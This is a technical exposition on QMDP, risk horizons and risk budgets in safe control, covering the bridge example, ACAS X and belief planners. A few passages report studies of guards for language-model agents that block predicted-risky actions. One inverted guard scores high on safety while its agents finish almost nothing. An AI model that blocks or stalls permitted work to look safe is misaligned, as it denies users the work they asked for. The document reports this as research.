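The table covers the whole run, so QMDP does not have a short risk horizon. It accounts for random changes in the state and for the controller's later reactions to them. It also accounts for uncertainty about the present state, unlike a controller that acts on the most likely state. At the bridge, where the most likely state is "sound", that controller would drive straight onto the ramp, at an expected cost of 10.

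QMDP leaves out uncertainty at every later step. The minimum in the first formula picks a separate action for each next state $x'$, which is possible only if the controller can see $x'$. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes this as assuming that all uncertainty about the state will vanish at the next step. Because QMDP assumes that every action reveals the full state, it gives an informative action no advantage over an uninformative one.

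### Why the value is optimistic

A real controller has to choose one action for all the states it cannot tell apart. Choosing separately for each state can only lower the expected cost:

$$\sum_x b(x) \min_a Q(x,a) \;\le\; \min_a \sum_x b(x)\, Q(x,a).$$

QMDP calculates future costs as if the controller will know the true state before each future action, so the QMDP value is never higher than the lowest expected cost that a controller with partial observations can achieve.

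The fast informed bound is a tighter version. It moves the minimum outside the sum over next states:

$$Q_{\text{FIB}}(x,a) = c(x,a) + \gamma \sum_z \min_{a'} \sum_{x'} T(x' \mid x,a)\, O(z \mid x')\, Q_{\text{FIB}}(x',a').$$

The controller in this calculation learns the true state one step late, so when it chooses $a'$, it knows the previous state $x$ and the new observation $z$, but not the new state $x'$. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that a single update of this kind lies between the exact update and the QMDP update. It also shows that computing the bound amounts to solving a fully observed problem with one state for every combination of original state, action and observation. With 9 actions and 17 observations, that is 153 times as many states as QMDP needs.

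The improvement can be large when the state keeps changing. Suppose the danger on the bridge is a gust of wind, which is present with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of the past. The vehicle can't sense or inspect for wind. Crossing costs 10 on average, the detour costs 9, and waiting a step costs 0.5 and gains nothing. QMDP scores waiting at 0.56 because it assumes the vehicle will see the wind from the next step on and can cross when it is calm. The fast informed bound assumes the vehicle will know only the previous step's wind, which doesn't help predict the current wind. Waiting then scores 9.5, so the vehicle correctly takes the detour.

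### QMDP on the bridge

In the original bridge problem, the state is fixed. If it were visible, the best plan would cost 0 if the bridge is sound and 9 if it is unsound, the same as after an inspection. The table gives the value of each first action when the bridge is unsound with probability 0.1.

| First action | If sound | If unsound | QMDP value | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
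| Inspect | 4 | 12.82 | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| Detour | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.38 |

QMDP values inspection, the ramp and the detour exactly right, because a successful inspection reveals the state and the other two actions leave no later choice. It gets the value of waiting wrong, because it treats waiting as an inspection that costs 0.5 and cannot fail. The vehicle therefore waits. Its belief is still 0.1 afterwards, so it repeats the same calculation and waits for ever. Its actual cost grows without limit, although QMDP predicts a cost of 1.4.

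A different starting belief does not help much, because the vehicle waits whenever the probability that the bridge is unsound is between about 0.006 and 0.94, and it does not inspect at any belief. The fast informed bound gives the same values as QMDP here because the state never changes, so knowing the previous state means knowing the present one.

Setting a deadline ends the waiting but doesn't correct the error. If the vehicle may wait at most ten times, it waits ten times and then inspects, at an expected cost of 9.88, which is worse than taking the detour immediately. Raising the cost of a wait above 3.98 would make the vehicle inspect immediately, but a designer would need to know the right answer already to choose that threshold.

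### The table behind ACAS X

The best-known safety application of QMDP is aircraft collision avoidance. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is mandatory on large transport aircraft, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It extrapolates the flight paths in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which replaces the rules with a table of optimised costs.

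Engineers first specify a cost for each undesirable event and a probabilistic model of how the aircraft move and pilots respond. In the 2010 design, a conflict has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of $\lambda$, which designers can adjust until the system reaches the required level of safety. The system minimises an expected cost and controls risk through a penalty, as in the bridge problem, where a failure carries a penalty of 100. Later versions add costs for strengthening an advisory or reversing its direction.

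A computer then fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the model may need as many as 10 million states, but the optimisation takes about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer, and the table occupies about 300 MB. In flight, the system uses the latest measurements to update its belief once a second, represented as weighted samples of the aircraft's positions and velocities. It looks up the costs for each sample, averages them using the weights, and issues the advisory with the lowest average cost, or none.

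Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, report that their implementation makes each decision in less than a millisecond. They prefer QMDP to using the most likely state because the latter would ignore the danger when an aircraft is slightly more likely to be safe than unsafe. TCAS uses such point estimates, with some extra rules to allow for errors.

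The table's values can favour a delay for good reasons. When two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the optimised logic sometimes delays an alert until it is clearer which will end up higher, because an early advisory might prove unnecessary or send an aircraft the wrong way. QMDP properly handles this uncertainty about future movement, but it mishandles the sensor error that will remain after the aircraft have moved.

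### Why the approximation suits this task

Kochenderfer and colleagues justified QMDP in 2010 by pointing out that an aircraft's manoeuvres have a negligible effect on what its sensors detect. TCAS tracks the other aircraft by radio whether its own aircraft climbs, descends or flies level, and satellite-based position reports arrive during any of these manoeuvres too. Ignoring the value of information does little harm if every action provides about the same amount of information.

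This condition isn't sufficient. If the bridge problem had no inspection, no action would reveal anything about the bridge before the vehicle committed, so all actions would be equally uninformative. QMDP would still wait forever, since waiting would score 1.4 and the detour 9. The approximation also needs observations that resolve the uncertainty soon enough to make a delay worthwhile.

Suppose, for instance, that an intruder is on a collision course with probability 0.1, a collision costs 100 and an advisory costs 1. An advisory now always prevents the collision. An advisory one step later fails 5 per cent of the time, and after that it is too late. Alerting now costs 1. QMDP scores waiting at $0.1 \times (1 + 0.05 \times 100) = 0.6$, since it expects to know by then whether an advisory is needed, so it waits. If the next reading is correct with probability $q$ and the system follows it,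 the true expected cost of waiting is

$$10.9 - 10.3q,$$

which is below 1 only when $q$ is greater than about 0.96. With a reading that is correct 90 per cent of the time, the best policy after waiting is to alert whatever the reading shows, at a cost of 1.5. QMDP waits in both cases.

Collision avoidance limits this kind of error. Measurements arrive every second and the aircraft keep closing on each other, so the system cannot delay its decision indefinitely, as the vehicle at the bridge can. But the argument depends on accurate sensors as much as on the observations being independent of the manoeuvres. It is also weaker for the pilot's compliance, a hidden quantity in the later models, because the system can learn whether a pilot follows advisories only by issuing one.

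### Simulated collisions and alerts

Near mid-air collisions are too rare for researchers to measure safety directly from real flights, so they simulate large numbers of encounters drawn from statistical models of radar data. They count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

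To judge nuisance alerts, they replay more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS alerted. They also simulate specific procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, and deliberately difficult encounters. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of tuning in which the team changed the costs, generated a new table and repeated these tests nine times.

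| Risk ratio | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 article | 8.96% | 4.80% |
| 2013 paper | 3.60% | 1.48% |
| 2013, collisions caused by the system | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| 2013, collisions the system failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |

The reduction is 46 per cent in the 2012 figures and 59 per cent in the 2013 figures. TCAS's risk ratio in the second study is less than half its value in the first, so the absolute values evidently depend on the test conditions, and only comparisons within a study are very informative.

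ACAS X also alerted less often. The 2012 article reports 40 per cent fewer alerts overall but 38 per cent more on approaches to parallel runways, which the model did not represent explicitly. The 2013 paper gives the reduction as 59 per cent in its abstract but 50 per cent in its text. The most disruptive advisories, those that told pilots to climb or descend, fell by 28 per cent.

The first version in the 2013 study reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. Holland and colleagues raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite, after which reversals fell to about a third of the TCAS rate. QMDP may have contributed to the frequent reversals, because a table computed as if the next state will be fully observed underestimates how often noisy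 measurements will make the present advisory look wrong a few seconds later. The study did not test this explanation, and errors in the cost function or the model of aircraft motion could have had the same effect.

These results are good evidence that ACAS X is safer than TCAS in simulation and interrupts pilots less. They are much weaker evidence about QMDP, because the two systems differ in their models, tracking and objectives as well as in how they use the belief. For example, in a head-on encounter between level aircraft, ACAS X issues its first advisory later than TCAS. The delay could be a sensible result of better optimisation, or it could come partly from the bias towards waiting, and a comparison with TCAS can't separate these explanations. The team also tuned the costs on the same kinds of encounters it used to report the results.

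### Flight tests and current status

Flight tests cover too few encounters to estimate a risk ratio, but they can show whether the software works on real hardware and whether pilots accept the advisories. The FAA scheduled a proof-of-concept test for August 2013, with twelve encounter scenarios and the existing TCAS surveillance equipment. A second test, with new surveillance software, was due in 2015.

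Work on formal standards was due to start in October 2013 at RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write standards for avionics. In 2018, RTCA published DO-385, the standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa. Holland and colleagues describe other versions for special procedures, unmanned aircraft and light aircraft. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, also lists versions for small drones and helicopters.

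After a standard permits manufacturers to build a system, airlines still have to install it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) describes TCAS as the system used on aircraft worldwide and ACAS X as an upgrade "being tested at Lincoln". The simulations therefore remain the main public evidence for the safety of ACAS X.

### Comparisons with belief-space planners

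The 2010 report suggested comparing QMDP with HSVI and SARSOP, two algorithms that plan over beliefs. Unmanned aircraft are a good test case because many carry cheap sensors with a limited field of view, and turning the aircraft changes what the sensors can detect. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues used a model with a fully observed state for sensors that locate the intruder precisely and a POMDP for the others.

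*Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, by Bai, Hsu and colleagues, extended this work to three dimensions. The model contains the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft. The unmanned aircraft has nine possible manoeuvres, which combine climbing, descending or neither with turning left, turning right or neither. The penalty is 10,000 for a near mid-air collision and 0.1 for each step of manoeuvring. One version of the model has a camera, which measures direction but not distance and covers only 15 degrees above and below the aircraft's axis. The other has a radar, which also measures distance.

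They solved each model with Monte Carlo Value Iteration, an algorithm that represents beliefs with particles and builds the policy as a graph in which each node is a manoeuvre and each observation leads to another node. The computation took up to eight hours, but following the graph in flight requires only a lookup. They then simulated 15,000 encounters of about 50 seconds each, with one command every six seconds. They took the results for SARSOP and TCAS from the earlier work by Temizer and colleagues.

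| Controller | Risk ratio, camera | Risk ratio, radar |
|---|---|---|
| 3-D belief planner | 0.00066 | 0.00089 |
| 2-D belief planner, continuous states | 0.0174 | 0.0217 |
| 2-D belief planner, discrete states (SARSOP) | 0.0351 | 0.0634 |

TCAS, with its own sensors, had a risk ratio of 0.0612. The 3-D planner reduced risk relative to SARSOP by a factor of 53 with the camera (58 in the paper's text) and about 70 with the radar.

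All three rows report belief planners, so the table does not compare planning over beliefs with QMDP. Moving from discrete to continuous states accounts for a factor of two to three. The remaining factor of about 25 comes from the third dimension, which lets the aircraft turn as well as climb and descend. A QMDP controller that could turn might have gained much of this too. The smallest ratios are also imprecise. If the encounters had equal weight, a ratio of 0.00066 would correspond to at most ten near mid-air collisions in 15,000 encounters.

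This safety required almost constant manoeuvring. The 3-D planner with the camera had an average vertical speed of 27.9 feet per second, compared with 5.1 for TCAS and 4.3 for aircraft with no avoidance system. When Bai and colleagues raised the penalty for manoeuvring from 0.1 to 5, the average fell to 6.3, but the risk ratio rose to 0.248, four times that of TCAS. They warn that a direct comparison with TCAS is unfair, since its designers did not optimise it for automatic control of unmanned aircraft. TCAS also gets its measurements from the other aircraft's transponder, which a camera cannot do.

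The policy's manoeuvres show more clearly where belief planning helps. If the camera detects nothing, the aircraft turns right for two steps to search a wider area. If the camera still detects nothing, the aircraft stops turning and flies level, because an intruder on that side has become unlikely. After some observations, the aircraft climbs and then descends to locate the intruder better. A QMDP controller would never manoeuvre just to look for the intruder, because it assumes the intruder will be visible at the next step anyway.

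The problem becomes much easier once the aircraft has detected the intruder. Bai and colleagues sampled possible histories and measured the gap between their algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the value after a single update. The gaps were consistently small just after a first detection but varied widely when there had been no detection. A small gap means the algorithm has already found a nearly optimal plan, and the plans it finds are short. Belief planning therefore probably gains most of its advantage over QMDP during the search before detection, but confirming this would require running QMDP on the same model, with the same sensors and penalties for manoeuvring.

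## What a short risk horizon misses

QMDP evaluates actions over the whole run but assumes that the state will soon be visible. A short risk horizon instead leaves out everything after the next few steps. This does no harm when the controller's current action doesn't affect later dangers. When it does, the controller may choose the most dangerous action available, and a stricter risk limit can make matters worse.

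### Small risks add up

If every step carries a 1 per cent risk of a violation, given that none has happened yet, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent. Ayton and Williams distinguish the immediate risk of a single action from the execution risk that builds up over a sequence.

The risk gate accepts any dose with a predicted risk of up to 0.25. If a controller chose ten doses in a row at this limit, which takes half an hour at one decision every three minutes, the chance of at least one violation would be $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94 per cent. This calculation treats the predicted risks as true probabilities, which they may not be. In the test by Liu and colleagues where nearly half of the predicted risks were above the limit, true probabilities would imply a violation at the next reading in at least 12 per cent of steps, but neither adults nor adolescents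 spent that much of the time below 70 mg/dL on average.

Kim, Thakker and Agha-mohammadi (2019), in *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty*, write execution risk as

$$\rho(b_0; \pi) = 1 - E\left[\prod_k \left(1 - p(F \mid b_k, \pi(b_k))\right)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $p(F \mid b_k, \pi(b_k))$ is the probability that its action at belief $b_k$ leads to failure, and the expectation covers the beliefs the controller might pass through. The same one-step risk can lead to very different totals. If half of all runs have a 2 per cent risk at every step and the rest have none, the risk of the first step is still 1 per cent on average, but the chance of a violation within 100 steps is 43 per cent instead of 63. If the danger is a fixed hidden state that either causes a failure at the first step or never does, the total is just 1 per cent.

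Kim and colleagues' rovers may make more than 10,000 decisions in a run, whereas planners that search forward from the current belief typically cover fewer than 100 steps. Each step in their experiments lasts 0.005 seconds, so 100 steps last half a second. Discounting also shortens the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure 1,000 steps ahead, or five seconds away, gets 0.004 per cent of the weight of an immediate failure. Kim and colleagues therefore do not discount.

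### Safe steps towards a point of no return

In the bridge example, the ramp is safe for one step but commits the vehicle to a crossing that fails one time in ten. A one-step risk limit of 0.01 rules out the inspection (0.02) and the detour (0.04), leaving only the ramp and waiting. Waiting adds 0.5 to the cost and changes nothing else, so the vehicle takes the ramp, which has an execution risk of 0.10.

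A limit of 0.03 on the first action's risk permits the inspection as well as the ramp. The inspection has the higher one-step risk, so a vehicle that compared only one-step risks would still choose the ramp. With a critic that has the correct long-run costs, 4.88 for the inspection and 10 for the ramp, the vehicle chooses the inspection, and the execution risk falls to 0.024. Tightening the limit to 0.01 roughly quadruples the execution risk even with this critic, because the limit then excludes the inspection and the critic ranks only the permitted actions.

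The result of 0.024 also requires loosening the limit to at least 0.04 for the second decision if the inspection finds the bridge unsound. A limit of 0.03 would again rule out the detour, but a one-step limit would still allow the ramp, even though the crossing is now certain to fail. If the vehicle has to move, its total risk is then $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 0.118$, which is worse than never inspecting.

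A two-step horizon would reveal the danger of the ramp, and a ten-step ramp would require an eleven-step horizon. In general, the horizon must extend from the last moment the controller can avoid the harm to when the harm occurs. An insulin dose reaches its peak effect about 20 decisions after the pump delivers it, but the formal risk in Liu and colleagues' analysis covers only the next reading. The critics in their method account for later effects, but like the critic at the bridge, they rank only the actions that pass the limit.

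Tightening can also stop helping for geometric reasons. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tests wider safety margins in simulated robot navigation. A larger margin made every planner safer on the simpler of two tasks, but it helped only up to a point on the other, which has more hazards, perhaps because wide margins close the gaps between obstacles.

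### Risk depends on what the controller does next

A longer horizon includes later decisions, so the risk estimate depends on a continuation policy, which is a rule for what the controller will do next. For example, the risk of inspecting the bridge is 0.024 if the vehicle acts on the result, but 0.118, as calculated above, if it crosses regardless of the result.

A predictor that learns from a policy that ignores its inspections will learn 0.118. It then rates inspecting as more dangerous than driving straight onto the ramp, at 0.10. A controller that relies on this predictor stops inspecting, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate. The ranking can change long before all the data are bad. If a fraction $f$ of the inspections in the training data are followed by a crossing regardless of the result, the learned risk is

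$$0.024 + 0.094f.$$

Inspection looks riskier than the detour once $f$ exceeds 0.17, and riskier than the ramp once it exceeds 0.81.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a predictor with a longer horizon for a simulated four-legged robot. It learns from runs of an exploratory or partly trained policy, and each training label records whether the robot fell or had another terminal failure within the next $H$ steps. A stumble that leads to a fall under an early policy may be recoverable under a later one, so the labels partly reflect how well the policy controlled the robot at the time.

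Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe examples in separate stores and draw a fixed share of each training batch from both. This stops the predictor from forgetting rare failures as the policy improves, but it also keeps old failures in use and changes what the output means. If 1 per cent of states precede a fall but half of the training examples do, a state with a true risk of 1 per cent gets a predicted risk of about 50 per cent. The method also gives less weight to later failures, which lowers the estimate. The output can still help compare states, but it is not a reliable probability of failure.

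A one-step estimate avoids most of this because no later decision falls within its horizon. The rule-based teacher that chooses doses early in Liu and colleagues' training affects which situations appear in the data, but not the true probability of a low at the next reading after a given dose. Short horizons have this advantage because they leave out later behaviour.

### Paying for information without getting the benefit

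Inspecting the bridge adds a risk of 0.02, but it lets the vehicle take the detour if the bridge is unsound. This lowers the risk by 0.094 compared with inspecting and then crossing whatever the result. A one-step score includes the 0.02 but leaves out the 0.094, so it always penalizes an inspection that carries any risk, however useful the result would be.

Kim and colleagues built a navigation problem around this kind of choice. A simulated Mars rover has to pass through a narrow gap without hitting the sides. It is unsure of its position, but it can measure the distance and direction to landmarks, more accurately at close range. The landmarks lie away from the direct route. The short-horizon planner went straight for the gap and collided more often than Kim and colleagues' planner, which visited the landmarks first and entered the gap with a better estimate of the rover's position.

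The collision rate for each obstacle length comes from only 20 simulations, so its standard error can be as large as 11 percentage points. The two planners also differed in more than their horizon. The short-range planner assumed that, beyond its horizon, the rover could drive straight to the goal at full speed without a collision. The other planner also searched a limited distance ahead, but it used a precomputed map of long-range costs to value the beliefs at the edge of its search. The experiment therefore shows the harm from a short horizon combined with an optimistic guess about the rest of the run, and a better guess might remove much of that harm.

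### Stalling

A controller that always takes the action with the lowest immediate risk may never finish its task. In the bridge problem, if the ramp carried even a 0.1 per cent risk of a skid, waiting would be the only action with no immediate risk. The vehicle would then wait forever, as it does under QMDP.

Waiting may not be safe either. Suppose each wait carries a 0.1 per cent risk from other traffic, and every way forward carries at least 2 per cent. A vehicle following the least-risk rule still waits every time. After 21 waits, it has taken more than a 2 per cent risk and made no progress. After 1,000 waits, the chance of an accident is 63 per cent.

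Hard limits can cause the same problem. In a simulation from *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025), a robot chooses among several short paths to its goal and accepts only those with a probability of safety of at least 0.95. If no path qualifies, it stops. Because this check covers a whole path, a longer risk horizon does not by itself prevent stalling. Stopping makes sense if new observations may arrive or an operator can step in, but otherwise the robot will face the same choice at the next step.

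The risk gate's fallback also picks the dose with the least risk. If risk means only the probability of low glucose, as in Liu and colleagues' theoretical analysis, that dose is usually zero, and repeated use of the fallback lets glucose rise. Adults under the risk gate spent 13.8 per cent of the time above 180 mg/dL, compared with 10.0 per cent under PID. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the fallback caused this difference.

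Geometry can also trap a short-horizon planner. In another of Kim and colleagues' tasks, a long wall stood between the rover and its goal. The short-horizon planner headed for the goal and got stuck behind the wall, despite an added penalty for staying in place. The number of steps it needed increased exponentially with the wall's length, but linearly for the other planners.

A safety score alone can make a stalled controller look good. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guards for language-model agents that carry out multi-step tasks. A model predicts the consequences of each proposed action, and the guard blocks the action if the prediction looks too risky. The table shows scores out of 100 for agents based on Qwen3.5-27B on office-style digital tasks.

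| Guard | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |

The guard with inverted predictions had the best safety score of the three, but its agents completed very little and so had few chances to break rules.

### Experiments that vary the horizon

*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) provides one of the cleanest comparisons, on a small problem where the controller can act to gain information. The best possible policy averages a return of 7.45, and exact QMDP averages 5.54. The table gives results for MCTQ, a tree-search planner that receives the exact belief and divides its simulations evenly among the actions.

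| Steps of look-ahead | Simulated steps per decision | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.04 |
| 1 | 768 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 6.37 |
| 2 | 6,144 | 7.30 |
| 3 | 2,304 | 5.69 |

Looking one step ahead gains almost nothing, probably because information helps only when a later action uses it. Adding a second step closes more than half of the remaining gap to the optimum, or 94 per cent with four times as many simulations. Adding a third makes the result worse. The three-step search runs as many simulations per action as the two-step search with fewer simulations, but they have to cover far more possible futures. When the planner concentrates its simulations on promising actions, the drop is smaller, from 6.96 at two steps to 6.74 at three.

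On a variant of Tiger, a standard test in which a tiger hides behind one of two doors, QMDP already matched the optimum, so a longer look-ahead could not improve on it. Every planner came within 0.06 of the optimum.

*AquaMend* (2026) also compares limited look-ahead with an exact solution, using an agent that probes its surroundings to work out which of several beliefs is correct. With three candidate beliefs, two-step look-ahead, which considers the next two observations, is optimal. With four, its risk score is 3.679, about 6 per cent higher than the 3.484 of both three-step look-ahead and the exact solution. These tests isolate the effect of look-ahead depth. On the paper's standard tests, two-step look-ahead performed about as well as the full method.

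Larger problems show a similar trade-off. *Think Fast and Far* (2026) reports that, when planning time was tightly limited, a planner did best at an intermediate search depth. The paper's rule of thumb is to look ahead about as many steps as the task would take without uncertainty.

These studies vary how far a planner searches, but Ju and colleagues varied the horizon of the risk estimate itself. They trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with stronger pushes than in training. Lengthening the horizon tended to raise the success rate under strong pushes, up to a point. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance of success and performance. A 50-step horizon tended to do worse than moderate ones, especially under strong pushes on uneven ground. Ju and colleagues attribute this to noisier training labels, overfitting and too many interventions.

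Other recent comparisons favour longer horizons but change something else at the same time:

- *Integrating Flow Matching and Model Predictive Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) tests maximum horizons of 1.8, 2.2 and 3.8 seconds. With the shortest, the controller sometimes found no feasible path. With the longest, it succeeded in all ten runs of every tested combination except one, where it succeeded in nine. But the longest horizon also used 15 controller instances instead of 5.
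- In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, the planners violated safety in 21 to 25 per cent of episodes with a ten-step horizon, while violations at 20 and 30 steps were too rare to compare planners. Each horizon had its own learned model of the world, so the horizon may not be the cause.
- *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) compares checks on single actions with checks on options, which are manoeuvres lasting several steps. Checking whole options was significantly safer on a map with random dynamics. It also changes how often the controller makes a decision.

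*SafePred* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate computers. On tasks with delayed risks, removing the guard's long-term predictions reduced the safety score from 99.0 to 93.1 per cent and the success rate from 35.0 to 22.7 per cent. Removing its short-term predictions instead reduced them to 95.5 and 18.2 per cent. If the test had 44 tasks, as the percentages for the reduced versions suggest, those two versions differ by only two successes. The agent evidently benefited from both kinds of prediction, but the test does not show which mattered more.

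### When a short horizon is more accurate

Prediction errors grow with the horizon. If an error in a robot's predicted position grows by 10 per cent at each step, it is 11 times as large after 25 steps and 117 times as large after 50. Errors in probabilities build up too. Suppose the true risk is 0.1 per cent per step but the model's estimate is 0.2 per cent. The difference is negligible over one step, but over 100 steps the model predicts a risk of 18 per cent when the true risk is 9.5 per cent. A limit of 15 per cent would then reject an acceptable plan.

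Zhao and colleagues found a loss of this kind when they asked seven models to predict risks up to six actions ahead in recorded runs. Several models missed many more risky steps beyond the first action, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Overall accuracy can hide such failures because, if 5 per cent of steps are risky, a model that never warns is right 95 per cent of the time. The models also had to guess what the agent would do next, so some of the loss comes from not knowing its later actions rather than from a poor understanding of the environment.

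A poor long-range risk estimate can be worse than none. *From Cues to Horizons* (2026) uses risk estimates to help predict vehicles' paths in traffic five seconds ahead. Estimates of risk one second ahead gave better overall results than longer-range ones. When the method calculated future risk by assuming that vehicles would keep a constant speed and direction, its predictions were worse than with no risk estimate. These results concern prediction rather than control, but a controller that acted on the same estimates would be affected by their errors.

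Even so, a rough long-range risk estimate can lead to a better decision than an exact short-range one. The exact one-step risk is 0 for taking the ramp and 0.02 for inspecting the bridge, which favors the ramp. Over the whole run, the risk is 0.10 for the ramp and 0.024 for inspecting, so inspecting is safer. Estimates of these whole-run risks would still rank the two actions correctly if each were off by less than 0.038.

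Zhao and colleagues also tested a nearly perfect short-range check. They first ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment so the guard could observe its immediate consequences. The safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. They attribute this to the agents not properly considering the checks' findings in later decisions. Delayed consequences may also have contributed, since running one action in isolation cannot reveal them.

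## One-step checks that control long-run risk

A controller that decides one action at a time can still limit its execution risk if the quantity it checks already accounts for later steps. This requires looking ahead at an earlier stage, for example by allocating risk in advance, proving a certificate or training a network. The limit's reliability depends on that earlier work.

### Splitting a risk budget

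Suppose a task has 100 steps and its designer accepts a 5 per cent chance of a violation. Equal shares allow 0.05 per cent per step. At each step the controller rejects any action that has more than a 0.0005 probability of a violation at that step, given everything it has observed. Let $V_k$ be the event of a violation at step $k$. The check holds after every possible history, so $P(V_k)$ is at most 0.0005 overall, and

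$$P(V_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } V_{100}) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{100} P(V_k) \;\le\; 100 \times 0.0005 = 0.05.$$

The first inequality is the union bound. The sum counts a run once for each of its violations, so it can overstate the risk but never understate it. The bound holds whether or not the steps are independent. If they are, the true risk is 4.88 per cent, only slightly below the bound. If one hidden fault causes all the violations, so that a run has either none or 100, the true risk is only 0.05 per cent. The bound is then a hundred times the true risk, which makes the controller too cautious.

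The proof also assumes that the controller always has an action that passes. At the bridge, a 5 per cent limit over five steps gives 0.01 per step. This permits the ramp but not the crossing that must follow, so the vehicle breaks the rule and its execution risk is twice the limit. To prevent this, an action should pass only if another action will pass whatever is observed next, and so on to the end of the run. Checking this requires working backwards through all the beliefs that could arise, which is the global computation that the one-step rule seemed to avoid. A system that can always stop safely avoids most of this work. The vehicle can wait at no risk, so under the stricter rule it would reject the ramp and wait until time ran out.

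To reach the goal, it needs to divide the risk unequally among the possible observations, as RAO\* does. The inspection uses 0.02 of the 0.05. A sound bridge needs none of the remaining 0.03, so the unsound branch may have a risk of up to $0.03/0.098$, or about 0.31, and the detour is well within that limit.

A controller that replans has to carry its remaining risk budget forward. If it resets the budget to 5 per cent at each replanning and uses all of it before the next, the total risk after ten rounds is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent.

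Zhitnikov and Indelman's check on each future belief can also limit execution risk. If, with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, every belief over the next $L$ steps gives the unsafe states a probability of at most $\eta$, the union bound limits the execution risk over those steps to $\epsilon + L\eta$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.0004$ and 100 steps, the bound is again 0.05. Their pruning rule keeps an action if and only if the action meets the requirement, so the planner avoids the second check of the remaining actions that RAO\*'s rule requires. In their simulations, their planner was much faster than a chance-constrained baseline, and collisions were about as frequent.

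Such small limits require a particle belief with many particles. With 200 equally weighted particles, the smallest nonzero probability is 0.005, so a single unsafe particle rules out an action under a limit of 0.0005. Representing a risk that small takes at least 2,000 particles.

### Spending more risk where it saves more

In 2008, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams called dividing the total allowed risk into shares "risk allocation". They later built it into the p-Sulu Planner, which plans for aircraft and spacecraft. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes the planner. A user can ask for a plan to fly from one place to another through a scenic area within 30 minutes, with less than a 0.001 per cent probability of failure.

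The planner assumes linear dynamics and Gaussian errors, so it can turn each share of risk into a safety margin. If the position error towards a wall has standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of being beyond the wall is at most $\delta$ when the planned path keeps a distance of

$$m(\delta) = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(1 - \delta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A share of 0.05 requires a margin of $1.64\sigma$, and a share of 0.0005 requires $3.29\sigma$. Dividing the budget by 100 therefore only doubles the margin.

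The same formula shows why equal shares are wasteful. Ono and colleagues describe a racing driver who cuts close to the wall at a corner, where this shortens the path, but stays well away from it on the straight, where a narrow margin gains nothing. Suppose one of the 100 steps is at the corner and gets a share of 0.02, and the other 99 split the remaining 0.03. The margin at the corner falls from $3.29\sigma$ to $2.05\sigma$, while the margins elsewhere rise only to $3.43\sigma$.

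The method was tested on 100 problems in which a vehicle had to get around a randomly placed obstacle, with a failure limit of 1 per cent.

| Method | Planning time (s) | Probability of failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised shares | 54.8 | 0.0096 | 0.666 |
| Equal shares | 0.42 | 0.0002 | 0.726 |
| 100 sampled disturbances | 41.7 | 0.124 | 0.635 |

Optimised shares used almost all of the permitted risk, while equal shares used about a fiftieth of it and had a 9 per cent higher cost. Optimising the shares took 130 times as much computation. (The paper's text gives this difference as a factor of two, which does not match its table.) The third method chooses a path that is safe for nearly all of a set of sampled disturbances. It had the lowest cost but exceeded the risk limit twelvefold, probably because the optimiser fitted the path to those samples.

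Ono and colleagues also tried a planner with a fixed penalty for failure instead of a risk limit. Depending on where the obstacle was, the probability of failure ranged from 0.096 to 1 with a penalty of 10, and from 0.009 to 0.12 with a penalty of 100. A penalty that gives the right risk for one obstacle position can therefore be far too low for another.

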